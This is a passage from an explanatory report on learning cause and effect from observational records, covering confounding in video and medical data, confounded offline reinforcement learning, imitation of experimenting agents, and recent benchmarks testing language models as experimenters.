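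Ordinary video breaks all three conditions, as well as the assumption that a relationship in the records still holds when the learner acts:

| Condition | What goes wrong in ordinary video |
|---|---|
| The state includes all common causes | The camera misses weight, temperature and anything out of shot, and people often know things that it does not show |
| The records include the actions | The frames show movement, but carry no record of the action or of how hard somebody pushed |
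| Every action occurs in every relevant state | People rarely do things they expect to go badly, such as pouring water into burning oil |
| The effect is the same when the learner acts | A robot's gripper may drop a glass that a hand would hold |

More footage can fill some of these gaps. Several frames in a row show an object's speed, and a second camera may show what is behind it. Missing actions are harder to recover. Suppose we have clips of people standing at a lift with a hand over the call button, and the doors open half the time. If we can't see whether anyone pressed the button, the clips are consistent with people pressing it half the time and it always working, but also with people always pressing it and it working half the time.

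Where positivity fails, a model has to generalise from other situations. A model trained on examples of water being poured on many things, but never on burning oil, might predict that water will put out an oil fire.

### How observational estimates compare with experiments

Nobody can fully check these assumptions from the records alone, but researchers can compare the resulting estimates with randomised trials. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with an American programme that had offered work experience by lottery to people who struggled to find jobs. He kept the participants but replaced the experiment's control group with people from national surveys. The standard statistical methods of the time produced widely varying estimates, many far from the experimental result.

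*A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) analyses a version of these data. Participants earned $8,506 less than the people in the survey, who had already been much better off before the programme. After adjustment for the recorded characteristics, the programme appeared to raise earnings by $1,068. The experimental estimate for the same participants was about $1,794, so adjustment removed some 93% of the error and corrected the sign. But the margin of error on the adjusted estimate ran from roughly zero to $2,150, so an analyst without the experiment could not have been sure that the programme helped.

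*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports a much larger comparison from medicine, which used American insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials. The researchers registered their plans in advance and matched patients on more than 100 characteristics. The correlation between the database and trial results was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the databases could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16, though the researchers made this division only after the main analysis. They had also chosen trials that seemed suitable for imitation, so a typical database study might do worse.

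In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the hazard ratio was 0.87. This ratio compares the rate of bad outcomes between two treatments, with 1 meaning no difference. The raw insurance data gave 0.57, which greatly overstated the drug's benefit, and adjustment brought this to 0.82. Across the 30 trials for which the researchers could combine results from their databases, adjustment moved the estimate closer to the trial's in 21 cases and further away in 8.

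SAVOR-TIMI, another diabetes trial, found no difference, with a ratio of 1.00. Adjustment moved the database estimate only from 0.65 to 0.81. The database study compared the drug with a much cheaper class of medicines, and its researchers expected some bias from differences in wealth, which insurance claims record poorly.

Some mismatches between trials and database studies may have arisen because they measured the effects of different interventions, not because of confounding. In IMPACT, a trial of a treatment for chronic lung disease, the treatment reduced flare-ups, with a ratio of 0.85, while the adjusted database estimate was 1.13, suggesting harm. Patients in the trial had to stop their usual medicines when it began, which may itself have caused flare-ups. The researchers could not reproduce this requirement to stop with insurance records.

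Two of the 32 trials were still running when the researchers made their estimates, so the results could not have influenced those two estimates. Both agreed with the trials, with ratios of 0.91 against 0.98 in one and 1.35 against 1.28 in the other.

Results from advertising have been less encouraging. In a 2023 study, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer compared observational estimates with 663 randomised experiments at Facebook. They used flexible machine-learning models to adjust for over 5,000 pieces of information about each user. For outcomes such as purchases, the median increase due to the adverts was 5% in the experiments. The better of their two observational methods gave 24%, and the other gave 64%. Facebook's software chooses whom to show an advert partly by predicting who will respond, and many of those people would have bought the product anyway. Adjusting for the recorded information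 did not fully remove the bias this creates.

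## When do other people's recorded actions count as experiments?

People on film, like Facebook's advertising software, often act on information that a watcher cannot fully account for. A *demonstrator*, the person or agent whose actions a learner watches, usually acts for a reason that the video may not show. Everything she does is an intervention in the everyday sense, but the watcher can treat it as an experiment only if her reasons are visible or unrelated to the outcome.

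### A driver who sees more than the camera

Suppose a dashboard camera films a careful driver. A hazard outside the frame, such as a lorry pulling out of a side road, is present 10% of the time. She always brakes when there is a hazard and never otherwise. A crash follows 20% of the hazards she brakes for, and would follow 90% if she didn't brake. Without a hazard there are no crashes, whether or not she brakes.

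| | Crashes in the footage | Crashes if somebody set the action regardless of the road |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | 20% | 2% (0.1 × 0.2) |
| Not braking | 0% | 9% (0.1 × 0.9) |

A model that treated correlations in the footage as causal would infer that braking causes crashes. If it then drove without braking, it would crash in 9% of moments, compared with the driver's 2%.

If the camera also filmed the side road, it would record the hazard, which is the confounder. A watcher would then see that the driver brakes only for hazards, and would have no reason to blame the brakes. She still could not work out the 9%, because it depends on the 90% figure, and nobody in the footage ever meets a hazard without braking. This is a failure of positivity, and more footage of the same driver would not fix it.

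Based on the bounds from earlier in this report, the crash rate would be between 0% and 10% if nobody ever braked, and between 2% and 92% if everybody always braked. The wider lens doesn't narrow either range, because this driver's braking already shows exactly when there is a hazard.

Real drivers also have information that recordings lack. Zhu, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data*, point out that a driver may see further than a car's sensors, judge from the weather that the road is slippery, or hear about traffic on the radio. Most methods for learning from such records assume that the driver, the sensors and the trained system all perceive the same things.

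### A model that leaves out the bear

A complete recording can still mislead a model that ignores part of it. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a game. A player walks into a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly, with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1 point, hugging the grizzly loses half a point, and running away earns nothing.

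Someone who hugged every bear would average 0.25 points. But a sensible player hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies, so almost every hug in the records earns a full point. A *partial model* predicts only part of what the player observes. If it predicts the score from the player's actions and leaves out the bear, it will predict close to 1 point for going into the forest and hugging.

This matters if the player can also stay at home for 0.6 points. Staying at home is better, because even perfect play in the forest averages only 0.5, but a planner that relied on the partial model would choose the forest. The error gets worse as the demonstrator improves, because a better player hugs fewer grizzlies.

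Any information the player used to choose actions acts as a confounder if the model leaves it out. Researchers still like partial models because predicting every pixel takes a lot of computation. A model that predicts each full observation in turn, and uses it to predict the next, avoids this confounding as long as the observations include everything that guided the player.

Rezende and colleagues' correction is to give the partial model one more piece of information, the action that the player *intended*. Their player occasionally takes a random action instead of the intended one, so all four combinations occur:

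| Intended action | Action taken | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Hug (the bear is a teddy) | Hug | 1 |
| Hug (the bear is a teddy) | Run | 0 |
| Run (the bear is a grizzly) | Hug | −0.5 |
| Run (the bear is a grizzly) | Run | 0 |

Among moments with the same intention, only chance determines which action the player takes, so back-door adjustment works with intention in place of stone size. The player intends to hug half the time, so the adjustment correctly gives always hugging a score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

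The researchers then used records of imperfect play to train players entirely inside each model. The player trained in the corrected model earned 0.6 points, matching its predicted score, while the player trained in the uncorrected model earned less than 0.6 despite a predicted score above that.

The correction relies on a record of the player's intentions and on positivity, both of which ordinary video lacks. The researchers could record the intentions because they had built the player, and its random actions ensured positivity. A film rarely shows what somebody meant to do, though it can, as when a cook says she is adding salt and then tips in sugar.

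### Whose actions are worth watching?

If the driver tossed a coin to decide when to brake, crashes would follow 2% of the moments when she braked and 9% of the moments when she didn't, even if the recording didn't show the hazard. Rezende and colleagues note that random behaviour removes the need for any correction, but that reaching interesting situations this way takes an enormous amount of data. A driver who brakes at random, for example, may not get far enough to record any motorway driving.

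Play and deliberate tests are often closer to random than skilled work is. A toddler who presses every button on a remote control does not know which one will turn on the television, so her choices depend little on what the buttons do. Tests by experts are less random. A mechanic first replaces the part she suspects, so the replacement will fix a larger share of the cars on film than of cars chosen at random.

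Mistakes can also serve as experiments. Suppose the driver glances at her phone 10% of the time, whatever the road is like, and never brakes while she does. Crashes will follow 9% of her glances, the same rate as if she never braked. The watcher can learn this by seeing the phone, even without seeing the hazard. This works only if the glances affect crashes solely by preventing braking, and if the driver doesn't save them for empty roads. Many mistakes don't meet these conditions. For example, heavy rain can make a driver miss a hazard, but it can also cause crashes by making the road slippery.

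Demonstrators who act for good reasons are also informative if they see no more than the watcher does. The record then includes every common cause of the action and its result, a condition that *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* calls "no unmeasured confounder". The condition still holds if a demonstrator acts on a whim, but it fails if they respond to a noise that the microphone missed. Screen recordings of video games nearly meet this condition, since the player and the viewer see the same pixels.

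When a demonstrator sees more than the watcher, some of what the watcher sees may be misleading. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) trained systems to copy an expert that steered a simulated robot through a maze. The expert had the robot's true orientation, but the imitators had only a compass, which the wind disturbed. Because the compass readings were correlated with the expert's turns, ordinary imitators learned to rely on them. When the wind changed, these imitators steered into walls and almost never reached the goal.

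Imitators that ignored the compass and used the robot's position, joint angles and speed did far better. Across all the tasks, the two best methods averaged 90% of the expert's success rate. But the researchers had supplied a causal diagram that identified the compass as misleading. These two methods also let the robot practise, so they did not learn from watching alone.

Watching several demonstrators helps if they have different habits. Suppose a second driver travels the same roads but notices only half of the hazards, at random:

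| Per 1,000 moments | Attentive driver | Inattentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| Brakings | 100 | 50 |
| Crashes after braking | 20 | 10 |
| Crashes without braking | 0 | 45 |

The inattentive driver brakes 50 fewer times than the attentive one and has 45 more crashes without braking. She therefore crashes in 90% of the cases where she fails to brake and the attentive driver would have. The watcher can calculate this figure without seeing any hazards, but could not have calculated it from footage of drivers as attentive as the first, however many there were.

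The driver's identity is an instrumental variable here, so the calculation fails if the inattentive driver also drives faster or on busier roads. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) develops a general theory for combining records from different sources when no single source is enough. The theory uses both instruments and proxies, which are recorded traces of a hidden factor. For example, moving windscreen wipers are a proxy for rain. The analyst still has to specify which causal relationships differ between the sources and which stay the same.

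### What experts never show

Skilled people avoid the actions that a learner most needs to see go wrong, and people who film them may discard the few failures that occur. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta et al., 2025) reports that driving models trained only on careful human driving tend to predict a safe future even when the specified steering would take the car off the road. The researchers added 88,000 clips from a driving simulator, including many in which a program chose the steering and speed at random. Without these clips, the model's error in following a given path on real roads was 37% higher, even for paths that expert drivers had taken.

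Robot models have the same problem. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on successful demonstrations of a robot arm moving a cup, then used it to predict the results of 30 failed attempts. In 27 cases, the prediction looked more like success than failure. The researchers then altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip, ran these on the robot and trained a model on the results. This reduced over-optimistic predictions to 10 out of 30.

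The robot's own failed attempts were much less useful than altered demonstrations. In a simulated comparison with equal numbers of failures, the average gap between the model's scores for successful and failing actions was 0.014 after training on the failed attempts and 0.124 after training on altered demonstrations. One likely reason is that an altered demonstration starts from the same situation as a success, so the pair shows what the change in action did, whereas an ordinary failure may have started from a harder position.

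The improvement had limits. On the main set of simulated tasks, the retrained model wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful attempts, up from 31%. On one set of tasks that the altered demonstrations did not cover, it still did no better than chance at telling success from failure.

*BranchDrive* (2026) uses a driving simulator to try several different actions from the same moment. An ordinary driving log contains only the action the driver chose.

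### How errors grow over many decisions

*Offline reinforcement learning* is the study of how to choose actions using only stored records. Its researchers call the driver's case a *confounded Markov decision process*, a series of situations and actions in which a hidden factor may influence both what the demonstrator does and what happens next.

Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) construct two such processes in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*. Like the two lamp machines, the processes produce identical records but give different results when somebody intervenes, here by following a new rule for choosing actions. The difference in results grows in proportion to the number of steps.

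To get useful bounds, researchers often assume a limit on how strongly the hidden factor affects the demonstrator's choices. This limit, called Γ (gamma), applies to the odds of an action. Suppose a driver brakes at half of all junctions, so the odds are even. If Γ is 2, hidden information could raise her chance of braking at a particular junction to at most two thirds or lower it to at least one third. If Γ is 1, hidden information has no effect on her choices. No finite Γ is large enough to describe the driver who brakes exactly when there is a hazard.

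An analyst can then ask how large Γ would have to be to overturn a conclusion. In one case, *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) finds that an adaptive treatment rule is better, and this conclusion holds up to a Γ of 2.78. A cruder method supports it only up to 1.32. That analysis assumes that hidden information affects only one decision. If it may affect every decision, the bounds widen exponentially and become uninformative after a handful of steps, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Kausik and colleagues get bounds that widen more slowly by assuming that the hidden factor at each step is independent of the past, as a sudden accident might be.

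A hidden factor can be easier to deal with if it stays fixed throughout each recording. Kausik and colleagues prove that in this case, under certain conditions, a method that groups the recordings by how events unfold can correctly estimate the results of a new rule. The weight of a box might be such a factor in a video. The camera can't record it directly, but a heavy box moves differently from a light one throughout the clip.

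Other corrections need extra information in the records. Zhu and colleagues use a middle step between the action and its outcome, much as the front-door method does. For example, a doctor may prescribe one dose while the patient takes another, so the records must include both doses.

A learner that ignores confounding in its records can do worse than one with no records. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* reports a simulation in which a learner chose repeatedly between two options after receiving 5,000 records of a demonstrator whose choices depended on a hidden factor. When the learner treated these records as its own trials, it favoured the worse option, and some of this bias lasted through all 10,000 trials. A learner that started with no records identified the better option after a few trials.

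The same work describes a safer way to use the records. The learner uses them to calculate bounds on how good each option could be, then resolves the remaining uncertainty with its own trials. The guarantee for this method is at least as good as for learning without the records, and much better if the bounds rule out a bad option.

### When the choice itself is evidence

So far, the demonstrator's private knowledge has been a source of error, but it can also inform a watcher who reasons about why the demonstrator acted. Goodman, Baker and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Cause and Intent*, give the example of a co-worker at a plant nursery who pours a yellow liquid and a blue liquid on dying flowers at the same time. By the end of the day, the flowers are growing again.

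The flowers may have needed the yellow liquid, the blue one, either, or both to revive. We can't tell which from the result alone. But if the co-worker knows how the liquids work, wants to save the flowers and would rather not waste effort, she probably poured both because both were necessary.

Goodman and colleagues express this reasoning as a formula:

P(S, U | A, E) ∝ P(E | A, S) × P(A | S, U) × P(S) × P(U)

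S is the causal structure, U is what the demonstrator wants, A is what she does and E is the result. The first term on the right is the ordinary causal evidence, which measures how well each structure explains the result. The second is the probability that someone who knew S and wanted U would do A. A watcher who ignores motives leaves out the second term.

Suppose the four explanations start out equally likely and the co-worker certainly wants to save the flowers. If both liquids are necessary, she always pours both. Otherwise, she pours an unnecessary one a tenth of the time. Seeing her pour both then raises the probability that both are necessary from 25% to 77% (1 ÷ 1.3). The probability stays at 25% for a watcher who ignores her motives.

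The researchers tested 15 adults, who each read nine short stories like this one and divided $100 in bets among the possible explanations. When a knowledgeable person performed both actions, participants bet more on "both together" than on anything else. They bet less on it when the story said they had found and poured the liquids themselves, although the physical events were the same. They also bet less on it when the co-worker drank the yellow liquid and poured only the blue one on the flowers, so they were weighing her apparent knowledge against what they already believed about plants. *Learning from others*, by Shafto, Goodman and Frank, extends this approach to communication and teaching.

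The same reasoning applies to the careful driver. If she knows the effects of braking and wants to avoid a crash, then braking for a hazard can't be more dangerous than not braking. Since 20% of the hazards she brakes for end in a crash, at least 20% would if she didn't brake. This narrows the possible crash rate for never braking from 0–10% to 2–10%, so the watcher knows that giving up braking wouldn't make her safer.

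This conclusion depends on the driver's competence, which may not be clear from the footage. If the co-worker at the nursery pours the yellow liquid only out of superstition, a watcher who assumes she knows what she is doing will wrongly conclude that the flowers need it.

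## Can an agent learn to experiment by watching experiments?

Suppose the co-worker at the plant nursery tested the yellow liquid by pouring it on half of the dying flowers and leaving the rest alone. Anyone who watched her would learn something about the yellow liquid, but also a way of testing liquids, which they could later use on a red one they had never seen poured. Lampinen and colleagues investigated whether a neural network trained only on records of experiments could likewise learn to run new ones.

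### Copying the method

The two lamp machines show why this could work. An observer can't tell by watching a machine whether lamp X switches on lamp Y or a hidden coin controls both. But if she has also seen films of an engineer testing other machines by switching on one lamp by hand and checking the rest, she can run the same test on this one. If Y ever stays off when she switches on X, a hidden coin controls Y. If Y comes on five times in a row, and she initially thought the two machines equally likely, the chance of a hidden coin falls to 1 in 33.

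All of this is consistent with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, because the films show interventions and the observer gets the decisive evidence about the new machine by intervening on it.

Lampinen and colleagues make the argument for any system of n variables whose causal graph has no loops. An expert works in two phases:

- *experimentation*: do(X₁ = x₁), then do(X₂ = x₂), and so on up to Xₙ, noting each time what happens to the other variables;
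- *exploitation*: use the results to choose the actions that best achieve some goal.

The experiments follow the same sequence on every system, so a learner that copies the sequence accurately will also carry it out on an unfamiliar system. It will then have the information it needs to infer how that system works.

Exploitation is harder to copy, because the best action depends on what the experiments showed. The learner needs a rule that turns any set of results and any goal into an action. It could in principle learn this rule from records, because it sees the same results as the expert, whereas the careful driver's reasons for braking were outside the frame. Only experiments can show whether a real network would apply the rule correctly to an unfamiliar system.

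There was already evidence that networks could learn to interpret experimental results. In *Learning to Induce Causal Structure*, Ke, Chiappa and colleagues (2022) trained a network on artificial datasets, each paired with the causal graph that generated it. The datasets included interventions on variables chosen at random, not by the network. The network learned to infer the graphs of new datasets, including some standard test cases unlike its training data.

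The argument also assumes that the expert's experiments are sufficient. If two variables have an effect only in combination, changing one at a time will miss it, so the expert must also change them together. If the variables fluctuate at random, one trial of each gives only a rough estimate of its effect.

### A link that never appeared in training

Lampinen and colleagues tested the idea with five variables, A to E. Every episode had a new causal graph and new effect strengths. The agent had five steps for experiments, and in each it set one variable to 4 or −4. It was then given a target variable and had to make that variable's value as high as possible.

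The agent learned by *behavioural cloning*, which means training a model to copy a demonstrator by predicting its actions. The demonstrator was a program that started from a random variable and set each variable once, to either 4 or −4 at random. It then took the best action for the target.

In the training episodes, D never influenced E, either directly or through other variables. This rule and the task's other constraints left 1,277 possible graph structures. In the tests, the strongest influence on E ran through D, and in the hardest tests the best action was to set D itself. The network had separate inputs and outputs for each variable, so nothing in its design made it treat D like the other variables.

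The agent still earned close to the maximum reward. Simple rules of thumb can also earn a good deal in this task, however, so the researchers compared the agent's choices with those of four such rules:

- repeat the experiment that gave the target its highest value;
- find the experiment that changed the target most, and reverse it if the change was downwards;
- set the variable most strongly associated with the target;
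- do the same after controlling for the other variables.

A made-up case shows how the first two rules can fail. In this task, any negative value shrinks to a fifth of its size. Suppose E equals 1.5 × A + B before any shrinking, and A and B are normally zero. Setting A to −4 gives −6, which shrinks to −1.2. Setting B to 4 gives 4. Both rules would choose B, but setting A to 4 would give 6. To find the best action, an agent must infer from the small drop at A = −4 that A = 4 would produce a large rise.

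The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly better than they matched any of the four rules, on both familiar and unfamiliar graphs. When the researchers removed the shrinking, the rules matched the expert more closely, but the agent still matched it somewhat better.

A version of the task with ten variables tested whether the agent had only memorised a sequence of five experiments. Only five of the variables mattered in any episode, and a cue indicated which. The expert experimented on those five and ignored the rest. The training data excluded some sets of five. When the cue later picked out one of these sets, the agent set each relevant variable once, left the others alone, and used the results to reach its goal.

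### What the training had to include

The agent's success depended on being able to experiment during the tests. Lampinen and colleagues trained other agents that could only watch the variables change naturally before choosing an action. These agents did much worse, even on the kinds of graph they had trained on, though better than agents that saw nothing beforehand. The original agent had learned from the records how to find effects, not the effects themselves, which were different in every episode.

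The agent also needed variety in its training graphs. When the researchers banned more links from those graphs, cutting the number of structures from 1,277 to 428, the agent generalised less well. With 195 structures it did poorly and showed signs of overfitting to the training graphs. A shortage of data doesn't explain the decline, because each structure can have endless combinations of effect strengths, so the agents never ran out of new episodes.

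*Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025) found a similar benefit from variety on a different task. The researchers trained small networks to predict what the output in a particular case would have been with a different input. For example, if y equals 3x plus some noise, and an input of 2 gave 7, then the noise was 1, and an input of 5 would have given 16. The networks had to infer the 3 from other examples in the same sequence. Their errors shrank as the researchers drew the training sequences from a wider range of distributions.

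Some other changes did less harm. An agent trained only on linear effects still earned over 75% of the best possible reward when the researchers shrank negative values in the tests.

The conditions were favourable because the expert was close to perfect, every action was recorded, the graphs were small and the agent had only ten or twenty possible actions. Films of real workshops are less convenient because a mechanic doesn't set every part of a car in turn, and the footage doesn't list what she changed. Lampinen and colleagues also mention earlier work by Kosoy and colleagues in which behavioural cloning did poorly on a causal learning task.

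An agent can use a method of experimenting only where it can tolerate the consequences of the experiments. A robot that had learned to try every action once would pour water on burning oil to find out what happens, which would spread the fire. For dangerous or irreversible actions, the learner still needs to know the effects in advance, either from records that are sufficient to determine them or from someone who explains them.

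### What explanations add

To test whether the approach works with images, Lampinen and colleagues used a game in which the agent sees objects as pixels. The objects differ in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent earns a reward for picking up an object that is unique in one of these features, but it isn't told which feature matters.

In the first three trials, the agent has a magic wand that can change an object's features. It might turn one object a unique colour and pick it up. If it gets no reward, colour isn't the feature that matters. In the final trial, it has no wand and must choose between an object with a unique colour, one with a unique shape and one with a unique texture.

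Agents trained on an expert's games learned to do this and did equally well with new combinations of features. They also handled a harder arrangement, in which changing one object makes a *different* object unique. At most two of the three features had this arrangement in training, but all three did in the tests.

In training, these agents also received a sentence explaining the result of each experiment, for example that the hidden feature was shape and that this object was the only square one. They learned to predict both the expert's actions and these explanations. Agents trained on the same games without the explanations did not learn nearly as well.

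A further experiment tested whether explanations could overcome complete confounding. In these records, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so no amount of such data could show which feature earned the reward. The researchers trained several agents on these games with explanations that mentioned only one feature, which differed between agents. They then tested the agents on games in which a different object was unique in each feature. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape generally chose the object with the unique shape, and the same was true of the other features.

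The explanations supplied the causal assumption that the confounded games lacked, rather than helping the agents extract more from those games. The agents followed whichever explanation they had received, so a wrong one would have misled them just as reliably. Similarly, a narrated repair video could teach a viewer which of two simultaneous adjustments fixed the engine, if the mechanic is right.

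The researchers also tried a text version of the game on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. The model received four complete example games, in which the feature that mattered was always one of two, such as colour or shape. It then had to play a game in which the third feature mattered. Chinchilla chose which object to change and which feature to test, and based its final choice on the results.

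It succeeded with the new feature only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and most reliably with both. With that help, it still did far better than chance when the researchers added an unexpected fourth object to the final choice. Without either, it had some success with the two familiar features but did not generalise to the new one.

For each test, the researchers picked the best of ten sets of examples, judging them on games with the familiar features. The result therefore shows what Chinchilla could do with good examples, not what it would have done unprompted.

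Chinchilla learned less well from an expert that experimented efficiently. In the main test, the expert always tried colour, then shape, then texture, even after finding the answer. When the expert instead stopped as soon as it found which feature mattered, Chinchilla did drastically worse in games where the new feature was texture. In those examples the expert had always found the answer before reaching texture, so none of them showed a texture test or two failed experiments in a row.

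### Reciting facts and reciting methods

In 2023, Zečević and colleagues were much more pessimistic about what language models learn from text. Their example is that air gets colder at higher altitudes. A researcher could discover this from thermometer readings and some causal assumptions, but a language model can learn it from Wikipedia. They call this a "loop hole" in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, because the causal knowledge the theorem requires is already in the data.

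Their formal version uses a *meta* causal model, whose ordinary observations contain the answers to questions about interventions on another system. An encyclopaedia is like a set of observations from such a model. This is the basis for their conjecture that language models only recite causal facts. An earlier version of their paper, quoted by Lampinen and colleagues, concluded that "we cannot expect any sort of generalization in terms of causal prowess".

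High scores on questions about well-known facts can't show whether a model can work out cause and effect, because it could answer from memory. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, 2023) reported that methods based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 97% at deciding which of two things causes the other. But Zečević and colleagues point out that in this kind of test the models are given only the names of the two things, such as altitude and temperature, and none of the measurements.

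Their own tests included questions that a model should not be able to answer from memory alone. Six of these described chains of cause and effect between invented things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". GPT-4 answered all six correctly, while GPT-3 answered none. Because the names were invented, GPT-4 must have applied a general pattern to them. But the questions stated the causal links outright, so GPT-4 only had to combine them.

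The experiments by Lampinen and colleagues are better evidence against pure recitation. Their five-variable agent could not have recited that D influences E, because D never influenced E in training. The researchers did not control Chinchilla's training text in this way, but the feature that mattered varied from game to game, so no text could have contained the answer.

A defender of the parrot view might reply that these systems recite a method instead of a fact, which is a fair description of an agent that copies an expert's sequence of experiments. But a method is much more useful to recite, because anyone who applies "change one thing at a time" to an unfamiliar machine will learn something that nobody has written down. How well the model applies the method therefore matters more than whether it learned the method by imitation.

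One reason for doubt is that training to predict the next word can teach a model to rely on misleading clues. Arpit (2026), in *CausalNTP*, describes a model that correctly answers 12 when told that Sara has 5 apples and buys 7 more, but answers 42 if the question also includes the sentence "The answer is 42". In ordinary text, a stated answer often predicts the correct one without causing it, as a barometer predicts a storm. Arpit added irrelevant sentences and false answers to the training questions but kept the correct solutions, which amounts to a random intervention on the clues. On school maths problems with similar distractions, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.6%.

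### Language models as experimenters

Researchers have since tested much stronger language models as experimenters, usually in artificial systems whose causes the models can't know in advance. These tests don't isolate the effects of passive learning because, as Lampinen and colleagues note, developers often train language models further on feedback about their own outputs. A model's success may therefore be partly due to this active training, while a failure shows that passive and active training together were not enough.

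In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a few records of imaginary crystals and let them change one property of a test crystal at a time. The models had to predict the resonance frequency of a second crystal that obeyed the same hidden equations, and state the causal graph. The researchers scored the graphs from 0 to 1, penalising missing and invented arrows.

With six variables and only observations, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its causal graphs scored 0.47. When it could also experiment, its prediction accuracy fell to 80% and its graph score rose to 0.80. Judging the model by its predictions alone would therefore favor the observation-only version, despite its worse graphs. A formula that fitted the records could predict the second crystal's frequency without the right causal graph, because nobody intervened on that crystal.

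Yang and colleagues also compared choosing experiments with reading about them by giving a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, a record of well-chosen interventions in place of its own. With four variables, its correct predictions rose from 48% to 90%, but its graphs became less accurate. They conclude that the model mostly treated the interventions as better observations. So a passive learner may not make full use of interventions even when its record contains them.

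When the models chose their own experiments, they tended to stop too soon, leaving about half of their budget unused. Failed runs typically ended with a theory that contradicted the model's own data. Making GPT-5-mini check its theory against the data before answering raised its accuracy from 48% to 60%.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) poses the harder problem of finding the *direct* causes of an outcome. On the gas grill described earlier, turning the knob affects how well the meat cooks only by changing the flame. To discover this, an experimenter must turn the knob while holding the flame steady. Lampinen's agents never needed such controlled experiments, because choosing a single action requires knowing only its total effect.

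Claude Sonnet 4.6 could usually interpret controlled experiments, but it rarely ran them itself. When researchers gave it the results of controlled experiments, it found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems, compared with only 9 when the other variables had been free to change. Even when the researchers showed it the causal graph and asked only for the sizes of the effects, it ran no controlled experiments in 15 attempts.

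Across 3,802 attempts by various models at systems with linear effects, Liu and colleagues attribute 94% of the errors to poor experiments. Most of these errors were Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The 94% figure ignores the ordinary observations that the models had also collected. Because these systems had no hidden causes, the models could have found the answer without any experiments by adjusting for the right variables. When the researchers accounted for conclusions that this adjustment would have supported, the share fell to 31%. So the models often had the evidence they needed but failed to analyse it. A short statistical script that did the analysis found the right causes in all 300 trials, while six language models together did so in 16 out of 48, typically with larger budgets.

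GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and found exactly the right causes every time on a fixed set of systems. Three other models never did so unprompted but began to when the researchers gave them a written five-step procedure. Their accuracy still varied, with the three models getting 87%, 73% and 40% of the systems right.

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) reports weaker results. A standard algorithm scored 42.7% at recovering causal graphs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%. But random graphs scored 23.6%, and Deb and colleagues treat these figures as a check on the test's design.

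Copying a fixed sequence of experiments no longer works when there are more things to try than chances to try them. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave models 15 experiments to repair a failing system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, that had about 25 controls. Twenty-five controls form 300 possible pairs, and each control can also be turned by different amounts. The controls had realistic names but randomly assigned effects, so knowledge of real greenhouses was little help.

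To pass, a model had to recommend a fix that achieved at least 90% of the best possible improvement and also give a largely correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with openly available weights stayed below 4%. The table shows how often the three leading models found a working fix for some of the faults, whether or not their account of the causes was correct:

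| Fault | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| The best dose lies between too little and too much | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Two separate causes each need a fix | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Models that tested a working fix almost always recommended it, so their main difficulty was finding one to test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, almost never repaired a system, even though it answered 96% of questions correctly in a separate test that specified which cause and effect to examine. Limited memory also made the task harder, because models could carry earlier results forward only through their own notes or by reanalysing the stored data.

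Practice may help where examples and instructions fall short. In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on the results of its own experiments. At each step the model proposed four interventions, a simulator showed how much a separate learning program would learn from each, and the training made the model favour the best proposal over the worst. With five variables, the program's median error was 0.61 when the model chose the experiments and 1.99 when a standard statistical method chose them. Without instruction, the model came to concentrate on variables that jointly affect another variable. The separate contributions of such variables are hard to tell apart. The researchers supplied the causal graph, so the model did not have to discover which variables affected which.

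## What do children and animals learn from watching others intervene?

Small children watch adults use taps, door handles and remote controls long before they can use them well themselves. Meltzoff (2007), in *Infants’ causal learning*, describes followers of Jean Piaget who argue that young infants learn little about causes by pure observation and have to act for themselves. Experimenters have tested this by letting children watch a new machine and then giving them a turn.

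### A machine that sometimes gives a marble

In 2012, Meltzoff, Waismeyer and Gopnik had an adult do the same thing with two objects in front of 24-month-old children. One object made something happen a short distance away and the other did nothing. The adult did not describe what caused what. When the children got their turn, they used the object that worked and looked towards where the effect would occur before it happened.

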